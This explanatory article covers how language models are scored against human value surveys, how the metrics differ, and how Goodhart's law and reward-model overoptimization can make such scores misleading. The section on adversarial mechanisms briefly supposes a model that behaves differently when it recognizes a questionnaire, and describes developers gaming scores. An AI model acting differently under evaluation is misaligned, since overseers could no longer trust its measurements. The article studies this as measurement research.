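# Goodhart effects when language models are tuned to match value surveys

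## How survey answers become a score for a language model

In a value survey, researchers ask a large sample of people what they think about religion, family, work, politics and morality, and publish the answers by country or group. Since about 2023, other researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models' answers with people's. They summarize the comparison as a survey match score, which measures how close a model's answers are to those of some human population. Researchers first used these scores to find out whose opinions models resemble. They now also try to raise the scores, which creates a risk described by Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less useful once people try to optimize it. How much this risk applies here depends a good deal on what the surveys contain and how the score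 is calculated.

### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and grew out of the European Values Study. Interviewers question representative samples of adults and record each answer as a number. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German social science archive. An eighth wave started in January 2024. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the survey's popularity among people who test models to its representative samples, multiple-choice format and breadth of topics.

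The Integrated Values Surveys combine the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study (EVS). They cover 666,907 respondents in 464 national surveys between 1981 and 2022. The data are available free and without registration through the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024).

Two American sources also matter. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a standing panel of roughly 10,000 US adults. Pew, a nonpartisan polling organization, picks them at random rather than accepting volunteers, questions them online or by telephone, and weights their answers to make the sample resemble the population. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the older General Social Survey since 1972 with a nationally representative sample. NORC's *About the GSS* lists civil liberties, morality and national spending among the survey's subjects.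 Pew and NORC both release their data to the public, so anyone can obtain the questions and the human answers together and use the same file to test a model or train it.

### From a question to a distribution of answers

An item is one survey question with its answer options. The instrument is the whole questionnaire, including the wording, the answer scales and the way people take it. To put an item to a model, a researcher typically writes out the question, lists the options with letters or numbers, and asks for one of them. If the prompt contains nothing else, the reply is the model's default answer. If the prompt first names a country or a group, the model's task is to predict how those people would answer.

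Language models seldom answer exactly the same survey questions as people did. Libovický (*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, 2026) dropped World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, which a model would probably decline to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". That left 143 prompts.

A country's answers to a survey item form a distribution, which is the percentage of respondents who chose each option. A single model has no population of respondents, so the researcher must decide what counts as its distribution. The literature contains several procedures for doing this.

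One method reads a model's answer from its token probabilities. To produce text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) takes the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the reply would begin and rescales them to sum to one. This takes little compute, but the resulting distributions are usually much more concentrated on one or a few answers than human ones. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), for example, a model asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy put 1.35 percent of its probability on the economy, which 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose.

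Repeated sampling is closer to how people use chatbots. The researcher runs the questionnaire many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts each run as a respondent. Libovický found that about 100 runs gave a stable average, but comparing whole distributions took several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. In a quicker variant, the researcher asks the model for 30 answers in a single reply. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) instead asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and report the responses. A second model then labeled the responses as for or against.

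Finally, the researcher can ask for stated percentages: the model simply writes down what share would choose each option.

The choice among these procedures can change a model's score substantially. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models to match the opinions of particular groups. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution of answers and the group's, so zero is a perfect match. GPT-4's error was 0.550 when they used its token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote strings of 30 answers and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did worse than that baseline by the first method and better by the other two. In a small experiment that suggests why, the prompt gave the exact bias of a coin, but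 the token probabilities for heads and tails failed to reflect it. Stated percentages and strings of flips came much closer.

For these reasons, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages. Stating percentages accurately shows knowledge of a group's opinions, but not the ability to answer as its members would. Meister and colleagues treat this difference as a gap between knowledge and simulation, and they found one in every model they ranked.

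### Three scores for the same answers

In a hypothetical survey item with four ordered options, 10 percent of respondents choose the first, 20 percent the second, 40 percent the third and 30 percent the fourth. A model picks the third option every time.

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of probability, times distance along the answer scale, that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 10 percent has to move two steps, 20 percent one step up and 30 percent one step down, which comes to 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70. Running totals give the same figure. The human totals are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 1.00, the model's are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gaps between them add up to 0.70. On a scale with N options nothing can be further apart than N − 1 steps, so Santurkar and colleagues divide by N − 1:

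0.70 / 3 = 0.23

They subtract this normalized distance from one, which gives 0.77 for the item, and average the results over all items. A score of 1 means a perfect match. They leave refusals out of the score and compare them separately, and they place a hedging last option, such as "about the same", at the average position of the other options.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the distributions option by option. If p(a) is the share of people choosing option a and q(a) the model's probability for it, then

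KL = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

summed over all the options. It grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose. In the worked item it is infinite, because the model gives zero to three options that people do choose. With the two distributions swapped, so that the model's comes first, the same data give 0.92 (using natural logarithms), and a reported KL value therefore means little until one knows its direction. KL also ignores the order of the options. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, if everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all" come out equally wrong. Durmus and colleagues use a relative of KL, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is symmetric and always finite but is just as blind to order.

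Mean squared difference uses only averages. Libovický rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the model's score and the human average for each question, and averages the results. In the worked item, the human average of 2.9 becomes 0.633 and the model's constant answer of 3 becomes 0.667. The squared difference is about 0.001, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

For comparison, suppose a second model spreads its answers evenly over the four options, as though it had no view at all:

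| Score (lower is closer) | Always picks option 3 | Spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized Wasserstein distance | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence, people's distribution first | infinite | 0.11 |
| Mean squared difference of average answers | 0.001 | 0.018 |

The model with no view does better on the two distribution scores, while the one that always gives the most popular answer does better on the score built on averages. Real data show a milder disagreement between scores. Libovický found a correlation of only 0.47 between mean squared difference and KL divergence across four models, three languages and six countries. For one of the models, LLaMA 3, the correlation was 0.28. To interpret a claim that a model matches a country well, readers therefore need to know which score it is based on.

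All three scores also treat each item separately, so they measure the marginal match but not how a person's answers to different items relate to each other.

### How close is close?

The distance between a model's answers and a population's is hard to interpret without a human comparison, such as the distance between two countries. On Libovický's WVS items, the mean squared difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The corresponding KL divergences were 0.07 and 0.44.

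The other reference point is the human sampling floor, which is the typical distance by which two random samples of the same population differ by chance. A model that scores below this floor has begun to match the chance features of one sample. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, estimated the floor by repeatedly drawing new groups from the original respondents and measuring each group's Wasserstein distance from the full set. The floor was 0.031 on a set of Pew questions and 0.033 on questions from the General Social Survey. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.178 and 0.208, respectively. The useful range of the score is therefore fairly narrow, roughly 0.03 to 0.2.

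The noise floor is also higher for smaller samples. It was 0.043 for Americans without a high school diploma, a small group in Pew's panel, and 0.013 for those aged 65 and over. A distance from a model that is nearly all noise for the first group can therefore be mostly real disagreement for the second.

### The cultural map

Some studies place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map instead of comparing answers item by item. Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew this chart of the world's societies from survey answers. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and its horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the map's ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion,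 national pride, an index of post-materialism, and an index of personal autonomy.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from the Integrated Values Surveys. They standardized the answers to the ten questions and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers along which respondents differ most. The first component corresponds to the horizontal axis and the second to the vertical. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats the exercise for 88 countries, gives the final step, a rescaling to the published coordinates:

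x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions. A model answers the same ten questions, and the same formula converts its answers into a position. The score is the distance between the model's position and a country's.

The map makes results easy to grasp, but each position rests on ten questions, and a country's point doesn't show how widely its people vary. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to answer as a typical human, and its answers placed it in the Catholic European zone. They also sampled 2,000 model respondents per prompt. These bunched together, many at exactly the same point, while human respondents spread across much of the map.

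### Two datasets built for diagnosis

Two datasets from 2023 strongly influenced how survey scores are used today. Santurkar and colleagues built one of them, OpinionQA, from 1,498 American Trends Panel questions. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

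Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar comparison across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

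Both teams tested existing models without tuning them on the new datasets. The scores therefore reflected the models' ordinary training and could be used as a diagnosis. Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", partly because a closer match is not always desirable, since some groups hold racist views, and partly because no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at once.

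### What an answer is evidence of

In psychology, a construct is what an instrument is meant to measure. Here the construct is the values that a model expresses or acts on, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the problem to personality research, where survey questions are noisy indicators of hidden traits. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. One check is convergent validity, which means that different instruments for the same construct give results that agree.

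Many language model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure, which is called construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. They found that 53.4 percent of the articles presenting the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent compared their results with another benchmark that measured something similar.

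Value surveys of people reasonably presume that the same upbringing, beliefs and habits shape both a person's answers and their conduct. In Libovický's example, a man who tells an interviewer that men should do their share of the housework will presumably vote for parties that agree. The presumption can fail in a given case because people do flatter themselves in interviews. But decades of research have also compared survey answers with facts from outside the questionnaire. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* counts more than 4,000 publications and says that they link people's values to matters as varied as fertility rates and the spread of democratic institutions.

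A survey that measures values in people may not measure them in a language model. Libovický notes that a model may endorse a value when asked about it directly and still write texts that contradict it. The model may also be repeating published survey results from its training data. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their surveys have limited construct validity for language models, because the questions weren't designed for them. A match score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Even before anyone tries to raise the score, how good a proxy it is remains an empirical question.

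Besides rewriting the prompt, the usual way to raise the score is to change the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as survey questions paired with a country's answers. Adapters, the best known of which is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), require fewer computing resources because they train a small set of added weights while the original model stays fixed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the other.

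## Goodhart's law applied to a survey score

A survey match score may lose its meaning once people try to raise it. Central banks had the same problem fifty years ago when they tried to control the money supply.

### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks trying to reduce inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money. Economists measure this quantity in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He later described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited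 observation and no deeper analysis, in an account that a central banking blog reproduced as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

The observation held up reasonably well. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a comparison of developed economies in which each country's targeted total behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The original relationships could still have been genuine. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

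The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the auditing of British universities. Strathern took the idea from a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but more absolute, since it leaves out "tend to". How far a measure fails depends on what goes wrong with it.

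### Noise, extremes and interested parties

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) that often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is ordinary noise. Selecting for a high score means selecting partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In a survey score, the luck can come from the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, or which respondents and questionnaire items were included.

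A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each model has a true value G, which measures how closely its values resemble a country's, and a survey score M, which equals G plus noise. Across models, G and the noise follow independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general rule for such cases, which here gives

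expected G when M = m: m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = m · 1 / (1 + 1) = m / 2.

Our best guess is therefore that a model scoring 2 points above average is really 1 point above average. Likewise, if one model leads another by 2 points, the expected real difference is 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, so there is about a one in six chance that the leader is actually the worse model. Averaging four sets of items with independent noise cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the real share of the lead from 50 to 80 percent. Averaging only reduces noise that differs between sets, so an error common to all survey questions remains.

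*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because one can discount high scores as in the example. Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, because a researcher can correct the estimate but can't select for the signal without also selecting for noise. The discount is especially important when someone picks the best of many models. Still, if normal noise were the only problem, a higher score would always be a better sign than a lower one.

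That reassurance does not apply to the extremal mechanism, in which optimization moves the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read systematically low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and says it is harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sharp.

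A language model can become better at predicting survey answers while capturing less of the variation among respondents. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave language models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries and counted how often the models predicted the respondents' answers to six questions. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had tuned on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer in each country would have been right 63.2 percent of the time, although identifying that answer requires the test data. This method beats every model in the study, but it misrepresents countries such as Nigeria and Germany by assuming that everyone in a country agrees. Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a reward for giving answers that were common in the respondent's country. Its accuracy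 rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent, while the spread of its answers fell from 73 to 21 percent of the human spread.

The adversarial mechanism requires someone with a goal of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt social indicators that others use for decisions, and with the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. If governments or companies bought language models based on survey scores, a developer could train on the public questions and answers and advertise the result as cultural understanding. The model itself could also be the adversary if it behaved differently when it recognized a questionnaire. A developer who accidentally includes survey results in the training data has no such motive, but this distorts the score in much the same way.

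### Changing the answers without changing the conduct

The causal mechanism is the most important of the four for survey tuning. In people, survey answers are informative about conduct because both come from the same values, not because the answers cause the conduct.

Fine-tuning can make a survey score a poor measure of a model's values, because it can change the answers directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The grades go up without the pupils learning anything new, so the grades no longer measure what each pupil has learned.

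The earlier example shows how this differs from noise if G now stands for a model's conduct. Among models that nobody has tuned on surveys, one that scores 2 points higher than another behaves, on average, 1 point closer to the country's values. Suppose training adds 2 points to a model's score and changes nothing else. A reader who applies the usual discount still expects a 1-point improvement in conduct, but the actual improvement is zero. Asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because the model's answers really have changed.

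It is an open question whether tuning a language model on survey answers changes only its score. The weights that produce those answers also produce its advice, its stories and its decisions as an agent. Training might teach a narrow habit for questions with numbered options, or it might shift a disposition that influences everything the model writes. In the second case, the better score reflects a real change, because tuning has acted on a cause that the survey answers share with the model's other behavior.

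Even then, the score becomes a somewhat less useful measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which improves their results on two different tests. Once every pupil has those skills, the remaining differences in scores come from other things, so one test predicts the other less well. Similarly, survey tuning could make all models somewhat better while making the survey a worse guide to which is best.

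None of this matters much if the purpose is to forecast how a group would answer. A pollster who wants to know what Kenyans will say about trust needs a model that predicts their answers accurately, whether or not it behaves like a Kenyan. The score then measures nearly what the pollster wants, although noise and extremes can still cause problems. The causal problem arises when someone treats the same score as evidence of the values a model acts on.

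### What happens to the goal as the score rises

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the law a mathematical form. The measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ (the Greek letter xi):

M = G + ξ.

They represent stronger optimization by keeping only a top-scoring fraction of the candidates, such as the best 1 percent, and letting that fraction shrink toward zero. They ask whether M and G still correlate within that group. Among all candidates the correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal. In the example above it is 0.71.

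If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the result of selection depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. When both are normally distributed, the correlation among top scorers falls to zero, but very slowly. If ε is 0.3, the measure remains useful down to roughly the top 0.4 percent of candidates. If the goal has a maximum and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, expected G rises at first and then stays level as selection becomes stricter. If the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal, very large errors are more common than very good candidates. The correlation among top scorers can then turn negative, and further selection does harm. For thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that selecting fewer than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive when the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. With a correlation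 of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts the outcomes mainly by what happens to expected G. Its definitions of "weak" and "strong" therefore differ from those in the 2024 paper, where "weak" meant that the correlation among the top scorers was near zero and "strong" meant that it was negative. The table uses the 2025 definitions.

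| Outcome | As M rises without limit | What it would mean for survey tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | M stays informative and expected G approaches its maximum | A closer match keeps indicating closer values |
| Benign | The correlation of M and G goes to zero, but expected G still approaches its maximum | The best-matching models are the right group, but their order within it means little |
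| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum | Conduct stops improving while the score goes on rising |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum | Conduct moves away from the population's values as the match improves |

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the benign case covers normal distributions even when goal and discrepancy are related. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. For candidates that score above a high threshold m,

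expected G ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the numerator positive, so G grows with m. With no covariance, the fraction approaches one half, the value in the worked example, as b approaches a. Without the assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, and raising the measure lowers the goal even though every distribution is normal. A survey score would behave like this if the models with the largest artificial gains in their answers regularly had the worst conduct.

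In their other example, which produces the strong outcome, the goal G follows an exponential distribution, while the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where G is smallest. Expected G then falls toward zero as the threshold rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so the relationship between G and the discrepancy matters as much here as how extreme the errors get.

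The theorems can't establish which case describes survey scores, because that depends on the distribution of a discrepancy that nobody can observe without a second measure of the model's values.

### A score that cannot rise forever

The theorems also describe a measure that can grow without limit, whereas a survey match score is bounded. The best possible Wasserstein distance is zero, and in practice improvements below the human sampling floor of about 0.03 aren't meaningful. An enormous error can't produce an enormous score, so the most alarming results, in which heavy-tailed errors dominate the selection, don't carry over directly.

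Models tie at the floor for different reasons. One might reach it because its general dispositions resemble the population's, and another because it has memorized the published percentages. A third might match the population on each item separately but combine the answers in ways no actual person does. All three score about 0.03, and their order is due to chance.

The value of a good score then depends on how other models got theirs. Suppose that ten models score at the floor, eight of them because of broad training that also shaped their conduct. A model picked at random from the ten has an 80 percent chance of being one of those eight. A few years later, tuning on survey answers has brought another thirty models to the same score without affecting their conduct, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The original models and their scores haven't changed, but the score is now weaker evidence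 that training shaped a model's conduct, because there is an easier way to get it.

A floor on the measure doesn't protect against harm either, because it doesn't limit how far the model can stray from the goal. The model's conduct can get worse at any point as the measure falls toward the floor.

### What a direct test would look like

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of a Goodhart effect in language models in 2022. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Studying what happens when a chatbot is trained too hard on these predictions requires many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies.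 They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n sampling).

The proxy score went up and stayed up. The gold score went up at first and then came down. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

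best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it still held at 60,000. The decline was less severe when proxies were larger or had more training data. Simple normal noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism.

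These were GPT-3 models, which the team thought were too weak for the adversarial mechanism to appear, a judgment that is now dated. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which in the 2022 experiments worked like stopping training early. But Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that such a penalty can fail altogether when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, because some models with a very high proxy reward and a small penalty still have a low true reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues could predict their peaks only because they had a gold score to fit the curve to, whereas researchers who tune a model on surveys have only the proxy.

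A comparable test for survey scores would need a substitute for the gold score. A team would tune a model on a country's survey answers in many small steps and save a copy after each. It would measure each copy's survey match. Separately, it would compare the values the copy acts on, for example in the advice it gives or the choices it makes for a user, with what people in that country do in the same situations. A control model would be trained for the same number of steps on the same prompts, but with its own original answers, to separate the effect of the survey data from the effect of training itself. The team would then plot both measures across the saved copies to see whether they diverge.

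No published study appears to have done this, though the search was limited. The closest is *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), in which Nie, Mai and colleagues trained three small open models to rate statements expressing one value, such as achievement or security, as unimportant. They then gave the models disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and checked whether the verdicts shifted in the expected direction. They used the kind of control just described.

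On new statements about the chosen value, the three models' ratings fell by similar amounts: 2.26, 2.39 and 2.57 points on a six-point scale. Their verdicts shifted by 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 percent on a weighted index of probabilities. This is evidence against the idea that tuning changes only survey answers, but the size of the drop in ratings was a poor guide to how far the verdicts would shift. Because the experiment compares only the start and end of training, it can't show whether ratings and verdicts would eventually have diverged with more tuning. It also aimed to weaken one value, whereas survey tuning usually aims to match a population. Ziaei's experiments do tune models on a population's answers, but they don't measure conduct.

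### What would count as evidence

A Goodhart effect here would be a weakening of the link between survey match and conduct, so researchers would first need to check whether survey match predicts conduct among models that nobody has tuned on surveys. If it doesn't, then a tuned model with an excellent score and unchanged conduct is evidence of a bad proxy rather than a Goodhart effect.

Suppose the link does exist, and among untuned models a Wasserstein distance lower by 0.05 goes with a 10-point better result on some measure of conduct. A model whose distance falls by 0.05 through tuning should then gain about 10 points too. A gain of only 2 points would be good evidence of a Goodhart effect, and a loss would be stronger evidence. Other evidence would be a gain that came early in training and then stopped while the match kept improving, or a large difference in behavior between two models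 with the same score, only one of which had been trained on survey answers.

The strongest evidence against a Goodhart effect would be conduct that improves by about the predicted amount, all the way to the sampling floor, in several models and on tasks not used in the tuning. A smaller but steady improvement would suggest that the score exaggerates progress but is right about its direction. That is a much milder problem, which discounting the score can fix.

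Two kinds of result are easy to overrate. Better answers to held-out survey items show that a model has learned more than the training questions, but a narrow habit of answering surveys could also produce them, because the held-out items share the questionnaire's format. A low correlation between score and conduct among the very best models is expected near the floor anyway, where most of the remaining differences are due to chance. It is compatible with the benign case, in which those models are still the right ones to choose.

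A noisy measure of conduct may show no change even when conduct has changed, which would look just like a Goodhart effect. A convincing test should therefore include a model trained on examples of the conduct itself, to confirm that the measure changes when conduct does.

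## Prompts that tell a model which country to speak for

The easiest way to raise a survey match score is to name the country in the prompt. This technique, called cultural prompting, requires no training and no access to the model's weights. A researcher who wants a closer match with Jordan adds a sentence such as "Answer as if you are from Jordan" to each survey question and changes nothing else.

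### Why one sentence is enough

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text in front of it. When a researcher asks how important God is, that text is normally just the question and its answer options, but the extra sentence adds the word "Jordan". The model's training data included a great deal of writing about Jordan, perhaps even the published survey tables, and much of it connects the country with religious belief. Adding the word therefore raises the probability of "very important", the answer most Jordanians give, and brings the model's answer closer to the Jordanian results.

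The added sentence doesn't change the model's weights, and the default answers come back when the researcher removes it. The higher score therefore can't show that the model behaves differently in conversations where nobody mentions Jordan. The sentence may affect the model's behavior while it is in the prompt, but that needs a separate test.

### Early results on the cultural map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The default prompt told the model it was an average human being. The cultural prompt added that this person was born and lived in a particular country, and the team repeated it for 107 countries and territories. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten wordings.

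By default, GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 units on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Cultural prompting reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36 and its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. GPT-4's average fell from 2.69 to 1.65. Prompting improved the match for 71 percent of countries with GPT-4o, 78 percent with GPT-4 and 81 percent with GPT-4 Turbo.

For the remaining countries, the prompt didn't help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48, and its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Its portrayal of a typical Finn apparently resembled real Finns less than its unprompted answers did. Both countries had little room to improve because they started so close to the model's default answers, but that doesn't explain why Finland ended up further away than the average country, or why Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

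The figures for single countries also depend on wording. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad gave twelve models the same questions with neutral, friendly or combative instructions, without naming a country. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, slightly more than the change for Finland, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. In 42 percent of the model-question pairs they could score, the variation from rewording and repeated sampling was larger than the spread between models. An average improvement over 107 countries is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing, but the result for any one country might be quite different in another tone.

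Tao and colleagues themselves warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday conversations.

### Adapting, acting and forecasting

The prompt in that experiment asked for role play. Other researchers have told the model where the user comes from, or asked it to predict what somebody else would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether these approaches are interchangeable. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic with Egypt and English with Kenya. Four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) answered each question in four versions:

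- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with no country.
- **User's country:** "I am from Kenya."
- **Role play:** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- **Forecast:** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

With one answer per question, pair, version and model, this came to 21,008 answers. To score them, the team compared each answer with the model's default answer to the same question in English. If B is that default answer, R the answer to the new prompt and H the distribution of answers among the people surveyed, then

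directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H).

Here d is the normalized Wasserstein distance if the options are ordered. If they are not, d is half the sum of differences, the measure Meister and colleagues used. A positive result means the prompt brought the answer closer to the population's. The team also recorded the shift, d(R, B), which is how far the answer moved in any direction.

The earlier hypothetical item, where 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent of people choose the four options, shows why both directional alignment and shift matter. Suppose the model's default answer is the first option, which is 0.63 away from the distribution of people's answers. If a country prompt changes the answer to the third option, the distance falls to 0.23, so directional alignment is 0.40 and the shift is 0.67. If the prompt changes it to the fourth option, the shift is larger, at 1, but directional alignment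 is only 0.27. The answer in the middle of a population's distribution scores best, but even that answer leaves a distance of 0.23 here. A perfect score is usually impossible because one answer can't match a range of opinions.

The average directional alignment was as follows:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
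| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast reduced the original gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Naming the user's country reduced it by only 2 percent. That prompt changed the model's answers by 0.166 on average, but nearly as many of the changes moved away from the population's answers as toward them.

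Forecasting beat role play in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude it won in seven, about as many as chance would produce. Claude's answers moved further under the forecasting prompt than when the prompt gave the user's country (0.209 against 0.150), but they came no closer to the survey. Gemini's top score should be read with caution, because the team could score only 79 percent of its forecasts, against 97 percent of GPT-5.4's. Gemini refused many questions, especially in Arabic.

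GPT-5.4's gain was ten times larger with one sentence about a country than with another, although the weights, questions and target were the same. This suggests that the score largely measures what the model knows about a population, since a forecasting prompt elicits that knowledge most directly. The difference would be hard to explain if the score measured values that the model holds. The English prompts ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which is a confusing instruction for a forecast, so forecasting may work even better than these figures suggest.

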